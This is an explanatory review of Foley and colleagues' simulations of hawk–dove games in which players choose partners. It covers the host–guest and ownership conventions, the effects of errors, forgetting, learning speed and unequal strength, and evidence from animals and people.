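Foley and colleagues describe the network under either convention as homogeneous and fully connected, and say it approximates a randomly mixing population. In their diagrams, the size of each player's circle represents its expected number of visitors. *Avoiding the bullies* measures unevenness by the variance of that number. Both the diagrams and the variance show how visitors are distributed across hosts, but not how each visitor divides its visits.

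For example, 20 players could form a ring in which each visits only the next player. Every host would have exactly one visitor per round, so the variance would be 0, the same as if everyone visited everyone equally.

The table compares several patterns. The last column is 1/Σp², where p is the share of a player's visits that go to each host. It equals 19 if a player divides its visits evenly among 19 hosts and 1 if it always visits the same host.

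| Pattern among 20 players | Variance of expected visitors | Effective number of hosts per visitor |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone visits everyone equally | 0 | 19 |
| Ring | 0 | 1 |
| Host–guest convention, δ = ε = 0.01 | About 0.3 | 2.7 |
| Each player always visits one host, chosen at random | About 1 | 1 |
| Two equal hubs | 9.5 | 1 |
| One hub | 17.95 | 1 (19 for the hub) |

*Avoiding the bullies* gives the figure for one hub, and also gives 1.12 for a random network of 20 players. The other figures are new calculations. The third row uses the earlier result for a player whose hosts all give the same payoff. The payoffs should be nearly equal once everyone follows the convention.

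The measure detects hubs well but can't confirm random mixing, because even a population in which each player always visits one random host has a lower variance than the random network. At δ = ε = 0.01, a visitor in the host–guest convention probably has two or three favourite hosts at any time. At ε = 0.001, the effective number of favourites falls to about 1.2. The favourites change, so visits even out over a very long run, but a snapshot would look very different from random mixing.

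This affects predictions about what happens when a player deviates, but not the payoffs themselves, since every host who follows the convention gives its visitors the same payoff. If one host starts playing hawk, random mixing would expose all 19 other players to it equally often. With favourites, a few regular visitors would have most of the fights, and the others might not learn of the change for hundreds of rounds.

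Errors would have to be much more frequent to spread each player's visits evenly. For 19 equally good hosts, the threshold from "Setting the error rate" is ε = 9.5δ, or 0.095 at δ = 0.01, about ten times the highest error rate in these simulations. A modeller who claims that a network is homogeneous should report both the variance of expected visitors and the effective number of hosts.

### The forgetting rates tested

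The article compares forgetting at δ = 0.01 with no forgetting. It doesn't report results for a range of discount rates, so it can't show how fast players must forget before errors stop leading them to the host–guest convention. *Avoiding the bullies* includes discount rates of 0.001 and 0.0001, but only for the weights on partners and only in a version where players' fighting strength changes over time.

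The article's strongest comparison is therefore between error rates. With δ fixed at 0.01, most runs end in hybrids without errors and in the host–guest convention with them. Foley and colleagues present ε = 0.001 and ε = 0.01 together, which could hide a smaller difference between those two rates. The estimates above suggest that there may be one, since at ε = 0.001 a host that has completely given up dove would need about two million rounds, twice the length of a run, to try it again with a visitor present.

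Varying δ more finely also requires adjusting the run length. Hubs lose their visitors over about 1/(δε) rounds, which is 10,000 rounds at δ = ε = 0.01 and 100,000 at δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.001, both well within the usual run of a million rounds. But at δ = ε = 0.001 it takes about a million rounds, so a run could end with hubs still in place, and a modeller could mistake an unfinished transition for a stable hybrid. Starting some runs from a hybrid and others from the host–guest convention would help distinguish the two.

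Foley and colleagues wrote the simulation in C++ and released the code on GitHub as ConflictAndConvention, under the account riedlc. Their article is in the *Journal of the Royal Society Interface*, volume 15, issue 140, article 20170835, though the Network Science Institute's record lists a different issue and article number. Further results on starting weights and learning speeds are in a separate file on Figshare, *Supplemental Information from Conflict and convention in dynamic networks*.

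## Changing the payoffs, the learning speeds and the strength of the players

In the standard hawk–dove model with partner choice, a host loses exactly as much by yielding as a visitor does, and all players fight equally well. Real hosts and visitors are rarely so evenly matched. In 2018, Foley and colleagues varied the payoffs, the starting weights and the speed of learning. *Avoiding the bullies*, by the same four researchers, made some players stronger than others. The host–guest convention persisted under most of these changes, although the test of learning speed was weaker than it looks.

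### Different payoffs for hosts and visitors

Foley and colleagues gave hosts and visitors different payoffs for playing dove. Against a hawk, a host playing dove earned x_h and a visitor playing dove earned x_v. A hawk still earned 1 against a dove and 0 against another hawk. The two players in a meeting therefore earn a total of 1 + x_v under the ownership convention and 1 + x_h under the host–guest convention. If x_v is larger than x_h, the population would earn more under ownership.

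In one set of simulations, the two dove payoffs (x against a hawk and y against a dove) added to 1 in each role. Everyone then plays dove half the time in the mixed equilibrium, which is also how the players start. Neither action has an initial advantage in either role, so the simulations isolate the effect of the ratio y/x, which measures how much better a dove does against another dove than against a hawk. The host–guest convention remained common, though less so where the payoffs strongly favoured ownership.

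In another set, a host playing dove always earned 0.4 against a hawk and 0.5 against a dove. The visitor's payoff for dove against dove varied from 0.2 to 0.9, and its payoff for dove against hawk was always 0.1 lower. With partner choice, ownership became the more common outcome only when the bias in its favour was very strong. (The caption of their plot gives the opposite direction for the bias, but their main text and the payoffs themselves agree that high dove payoffs for visitors favour ownership.)

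The most extreme case suggests why the bias has to be so strong. In that case, a visitor playing dove earns 0.8 against a hawk and 0.9 against a dove, so hawk is better only if more than eight ninths of hosts play dove. With the hosts' payoffs, the threshold would be four ninths. Visitors therefore tend to learn dove early, and they then earn only 12.5% more from a dove host than from a hawk host. As a result, dove hosts never attract the crowd of hawk visitors that usually starts the move towards the host–guest convention. When the bias is smaller, many visitors still play hawk at first and keep going back to the dove hosts.

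A population can therefore settle on the convention with the lower total payoff. If yielding earns visitors 0.5 and hosts 0.4, the two players in each meeting together earn 1.5 under ownership and 1.4 under the host–guest convention.

With random partners, the bias had a more gradual effect, and the favoured convention became more common in proportion to the bias. Random starting weights, which favour the host–guest convention when players choose their partners, added noise here.

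### Learning faster or slower about partners

In the stag hunt, how fast players learned about partners largely determined whether they ended up hunting stag or hare. Foley and colleagues found a much smaller effect in hawk–dove, at least when players made errors.

| | No errors | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Faster learning about partners | Hybrid or network solutions, and no conventions | Mostly the host–guest convention |
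| Faster learning about actions | Early settlement on one of the two conventions, with a fairly even network | The same |

They also found that the host–guest convention emerged less often when players learned about partners slowly than when they learned quickly. This supports their explanation that partner choice breaks the tie between the two conventions. If players settle how to act before they have preferences about whom to visit, the ownership convention is more likely to emerge.

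In *Avoiding the bullies*, they tested a wider range of speeds by multiplying each payoff by a factor v before adding it to the partner weight:

w′ = (1 − δ) · w + v · π

The payoffs that players used to learn actions stayed the same. The convention survived even when v was 1/100,000, and the researchers conclude that very slow learning about partners is enough to sustain it.

But this test slows learning only at the start of a run. Dividing the equation by v gives the ordinary updating rule for w/v, and a player's choices depend only on the ratios between weights. Setting v to 0.1 is therefore the same as keeping v at 1 and starting every partner weight at 10. Those starting weights then fade by 1% per round.

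With v = 1/100,000 and 20 players, a player in effect starts with a total partner weight of 1.9 million. If each visit has a payoff of 1, the payoffs build up a total weight of about 100, and the starting weights fade to that level in about 1,000 rounds. The player then learns about partners at the usual speed for the remaining 999,000 rounds. With v = 0.1, the delay is only about 65 rounds.

The same reasoning explains why errors matter so much in the table. Changing v or the starting weights affects only the early rounds. Without errors, players can lock in during those rounds, which makes the effect permanent, but with errors they have most of a million rounds to recover.

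To slow learning throughout a run, a modeller has to lower the discount rate on the partner weights. The four researchers did this only in a version where players' strength changes over time.

### When the strongest player stops yielding

The 2021 model ranks 20 players from strongest to weakest. When two hawks meet, the stronger one earns f and the weaker one earns nothing. A dove earns 0.4 against a hawk and 0.6 against a dove. Players don't know anyone's rank, but they learn from their payoffs which hosts and actions are profitable. The results are averages over 200 runs of a million rounds each, with δ kept at 0.01.

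Under either convention, everyone in one role plays hawk, and a player in the other role earns x by yielding, here 0.4. The strongest player would win any fight and earn f instead. Against a dove, it earns more from hawk anyway. So if

f ≥ x

the strongest player never does worse by playing hawk, whatever the others do. When f equals x exactly, hawk and dove pay it the same against a hawk, but hawk still pays more against anyone who plays dove.

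The condition for other players depends on how many opponents they can beat. With N players and random pairing, the player ranked i is stronger than its partner with probability

R = (N − i)/(N − 1)

If partners of every rank play hawk with probability P, this player expects P · R · f + (1 − P) from hawk and P · x + (1 − P) · y from dove. As long as R · f is below x, hawk is better when

P < (1 − y) / (1 − y + x − R · f)

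The right-hand side reaches 1 when R · f = x. From that point on, hawk is at least as good as dove however often the partners play hawk. The weakest player has R = 0, so it should yield in both roles if more than half of its partners play hawk, as in the ordinary mixed equilibrium for these payoffs.

| Payoff to the winner (f) | Players out of 20 who never lose by always playing hawk |
|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | 0 |
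| 0.4 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 7 |
| 0.7 | 9 |
| 0.76 | 10 |
| 1 | 12 |

The supplement to *Avoiding the bullies* gives the formula behind this table and the case of f = 0.76. The size of the population doesn't affect the threshold for the strongest player and only slightly affects the threshold for the second-strongest, which is 0.42 with 20 players.

### Random and chosen partners among unequal players

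The simulations with random pairing closely matched these calculations. When f was below 0.4, each convention appeared in about half the runs. From 0.4 upwards, the strongest players came to play hawk in both roles (the researchers call them bullies), while the others kept to a convention. Near f = 0.7 the convention collapsed, and the stronger half of the population always played hawk while the weaker half always played dove.

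Between the two thresholds, even the weakest player could still play hawk as a visitor in runs that reached the host–guest convention. It would have lost every fight, but most hosts had learned to yield because stronger players also visited them.

Fights made up 31% of meetings under random pairing, apparently at f = 0.6, which is close to the 35% expected from the table. If seven of the 20 players are bullies, the player who is supposed to yield is a bully in seven of every 20 meetings. The other player always plays hawk, so all of these meetings are fights.

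With partner choice, most players kept the convention at every value of f. Bullies still appeared once f reached 0.4, but only about four of the 20 players were bullies at f = 0.7 and about three at f = 0.9. The calculation for random pairing gives nine and eleven, respectively.

There are fewer bullies because visitors look for hosts they can beat. A visitor playing hawk earns 1 from any host that yields, but if the host fights, the visitor earns f from a weaker host and nothing from a stronger one. Players therefore learn to visit those below them in rank. As a result, a middle-ranked host receives mostly stronger visitors, so it wins few fights by playing hawk at home. The strongest player can visit anyone, and the others avoid its home.

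Once f reached 0.4, populations with partner choice always settled on the host–guest convention. Ownership would require weaker players to yield when they visit, but even the second-weakest player can visit the weakest and win.

Partner choice also reversed the relationship between strength and income. Under random pairing, bullies earned the most. When players chose their partners, the weakest player earned the most because it received the most visitors, and even a host that always yields earns 0.4 per visit. A bully with no visitors earns about 1 per round from its own visit, while a dove host with four visitors earns 1.6 from them and about 1 more from its own visit.

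Inequality also made hubs less common. They were most pronounced at f = 0.2, and hardly any runs produced one when f was 0.7 or higher. Players who can win fights have clear reasons to visit several weaker hosts, so fewer of them gather around whichever host happens to play dove first.

The four researchers found the same overall pattern in populations of up to 500, though they did only 20 runs at the largest size. They didn't give the error rate for any of these simulations or report varying it, so the results can't show whether bullies would still lose their visitors, or whether the convention would still survive, if players made errors ten times as often.

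### Strength that depends on earnings

In a third version, the players' ranks changed every 1,000 rounds according to their total earnings so far. Below f = 0.4, the ranks stayed the same. Above it, players went through cycles:

1. A host that yields attracts many visitors, earns more than the others and rises in rank.
2. Near the top, it learns that it can win fights at home and starts playing hawk there.
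3. Its visitors learn to avoid it, so its income falls and other players overtake it.
4. It loses more of its fights, learns to yield again and regains visitors.

Throughout the cycle, nearly all visitors play hawk. Only behaviour at home changes, so the host–guest convention persists in the population while individuals leave it and come back. Fights made up about 11% of meetings, mostly because visitors can't tell that a host has become stronger until they lose to it.

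| | Random partners | Chosen partners, fixed ranks | Chosen partners, changing ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention at high f | Collapses | Most players follow it | Most players follow it at any given time |
| Share of meetings that are fights | 31% | Low | 11% |
| Who earns most | The strongest | The weakest | Nobody in the long run |

The cycles were shorter when f was higher, possibly in part because a host that has reached the top is then more likely to switch to hawk after trying it by mistake, which it must do first. The earlier method for estimating the effect of mistakes gives only about a 1% chance of switching after such a mistake at f = 0.4, where hawk earns the host no more than dove does. The chance rises to about 71% at f = 0.7.

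Over a whole run, the players spent about equal time at each rank and ended with equal earnings. The model's design makes this result likely, because rank depends on total earnings and high rank leads to behaviour that drives visitors away. Anyone who gets ahead soon earns less. When partners are assigned at random, bullies can't lose their visitors, and the ranks never change.

The result also depends on hosts being able to profit from yielding. In one variation, the researchers subtracted a fixed amount per meeting from the earnings that determined rank. When this amount was at least 0.4, a host that yielded to a hawk no longer gained any rank from the visit, and the cycles disappeared. Visitors still learned to play hawk, and most hosts still learned to play dove.

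The cycles also became much longer when the researchers lowered the discount rate on partner weights to 0.001 or 0.0001. At f = 0.4, some cycles lasted longer than the million-round run in 2.5% of simulations with a rate of 0.001 and 25% with a rate of 0.0001. At f = 0.7, this happened in only 1% of simulations, even with a rate of 0.0001.

Lowering δ, which slows forgetting, also makes errors spread a player's visits more evenly. If ε = 0.01 and all 19 hosts are equally good, the earlier formula shows a visitor's effective number of hosts rising from 2.7 at δ = 0.01 to about 10 at δ = 0.001 and 17 at δ = 0.0001. Weaker preferences among hosts, as well as slower learning, could therefore contribute to the longer cycles. A modeller could separate the two effects by lowering the error rate for partner choice in proportion to δ.

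### Is ownership a convention?

Many animals defend territories, so the rarity of the ownership convention in these models needs explaining. The biologist John Maynard Smith had proposed that respect for ownership is a conventional way to avoid fights, but the host–guest convention avoids them just as well. Foley and colleagues cite Brian Skyrms's answer that individual learners who respond to small differences in the value of a territory, or in the owner's fighting ability, could come to favour ownership strongly.

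Their own simulations count against that answer when players choose their partners, because a small bias in the payoffs wasn't enough. Even with random partners, the bias made ownership only somewhat more common. They conclude that territorial behaviour is widespread because holding a territory is valuable in itself.

Smead and Forber (2020) argue in *Convention and the Origins of Ownership* that ownership would be a convention when little is at stake, but that it rarely evolves under those conditions. It predominates when a lot is at stake, but is then no longer conventional.

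A small change to the model illustrates the second case. Suppose that a host who yields to a hawk earns 0.2 but loses a territory worth 0.3. Yielding leaves the host with −0.1, which is worse than the 0 from a fight. If the territory is only at risk when the host yields to a hawk, hawk is always the host's better action, so visitors do best to yield. Ownership is then the only equilibrium. On Lewis's account, it is not a convention in this case, because a convention needs an alternative that people could have followed.

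The host is in the same position as the strongest player when f exceeds x, because both do better by fighting than by yielding. Foley and colleagues' search of the payoffs could not include this case because they studied only games in which yielding to a hawk is better than fighting one. Both conventions were therefore always possible in their games.

They acknowledge that their model leaves out severe scarcity. In it, a host who yields either keeps its territory or can easily find another, and nobody dies or loses every chance to mate. If territories were scarce and necessary for survival, holding one would affect much more than the payoff from a single meeting. This is a serious limitation if the model is meant to explain animal territories, but less serious if it is meant to explain low-stakes disputes, such as who takes the best chair.

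Skyrms's argument is also easier to defend than the 2021 results might suggest, because that model makes each player equally strong at home and away. In nature, owners may be stronger than intruders on average, because strong animals win territories. That would favour hawk for hosts in particular, as the payoff biases in the 2018 study did. Neither study simulated this advantage, and whether it would be enough to support Skyrms's argument depends on its size.

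The objection that a pattern is not really a convention also applies to the host–guest pattern, because it is the only pattern that appears once f reaches x and players choose their partners. The four researchers accept that calling it a convention in that case depends on whether the definition requires a workable alternative.

Smead and Forber also argue that conventional ownership can begin in a nonconventional way. Ownership might become established while territories are scarce and remain after they become plentiful. The learning model gives this some support, because once nearly all hosts play hawk, visitors have few dove hosts to find. At that point the host–guest convention would be a real alternative, and ownership would have become conventional.

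The preference for the host–guest convention also depends on how players learn. In *Pairwise interact-and-imitate dynamics*, players imitate instead of learning by reinforcement. A hawk always earns more than the dove it meets, and the only stable outcome is for everyone to play hawk. The article then discusses respect for ownership as a possible remedy.

### Evidence from animals and people

Some animals seem to follow an ownership rule. *Mice in social conflict show rule-observance behavior enhancing long-term benefit* lists butterflies, damselflies and social spiders among the species in which an intruder retreats from a resident, however well the resident could fight. Strength alone doesn't easily explain this pattern, so it is some of the best evidence for a convention. But it doesn't rule out Smead and Forber's explanation, since residents might fight harder for a territory they value.

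The Mexican spider *Oecobius civitas* is a well-known example of the opposite rule. J. Wesley Burgess reported in 1976 that a spider driven from its hiding place may take refuge in another spider's, and that the occupant then leaves without a fight and looks for a new shelter. This fits the host–guest pattern, and other shelters are presumably easy enough to find, as Foley and colleagues' model assumes.

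These cases don't test the effect of partner choice. In the model, a visitor has to remember individual hosts and return to those that yielded. An insect that comes across an occupied perch may do neither. Random pairing would then be the better comparison, and ownership appears in half of the runs with random pairing.

The evidence about host and guest roles among people is mostly anecdotal. In D'Amore-McKim School of Business' *The evolution of conflict resolution*, Riedl gives the example of a host and a guest who both want the last appetizer. The host usually gives it to the guest. This custom matches the simulations, but people also learn manners from their parents and expect to be guests themselves. Foley and colleagues cite experiments in which people readily learned correlated equilibria, and others in which choosing partners promoted cooperation. Neither finding shows which of the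 two conventions people would reach.

*The ecology of wealth inequality in animal societies*, a 2022 review, reports that cooperation usually falls when individuals differ in the resources they can contribute, but can rise when they differ in social influence, because such differences can help a group coordinate. Fighting strength in the 2021 model is neither a contributed resource nor social influence, but it also helps players coordinate by ruling out one of the two conventions.

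Earlier experiments found that some species cooperate less when one animal can take most of the reward. However, *Anything for a cheerio* (2021) found that capuchin monkeys consistently coordinated for unequal payoffs in an assurance game, or stag hunt. This result may not carry over to hawk–dove, where one of the two players has to yield.

A direct test would have people play hawk–dove as hosts and visitors, with some groups choosing whom to visit and others meeting at random. The model predicts an even split between the conventions in the random groups and mostly host–guest play in the others. The experiment could be too short to show this, because hubs in the simulations peaked only around round 5,000, whereas the longest of the 12 games that Erev and Roth analysed lasted 640 rounds. People who forget faster than 1% per round might settle sooner, but neither study simulated faster forgetting.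 An experimenter would first need to run the model at several higher discount rates to find out whether it still predicts the host–guest convention within a few hundred rounds.
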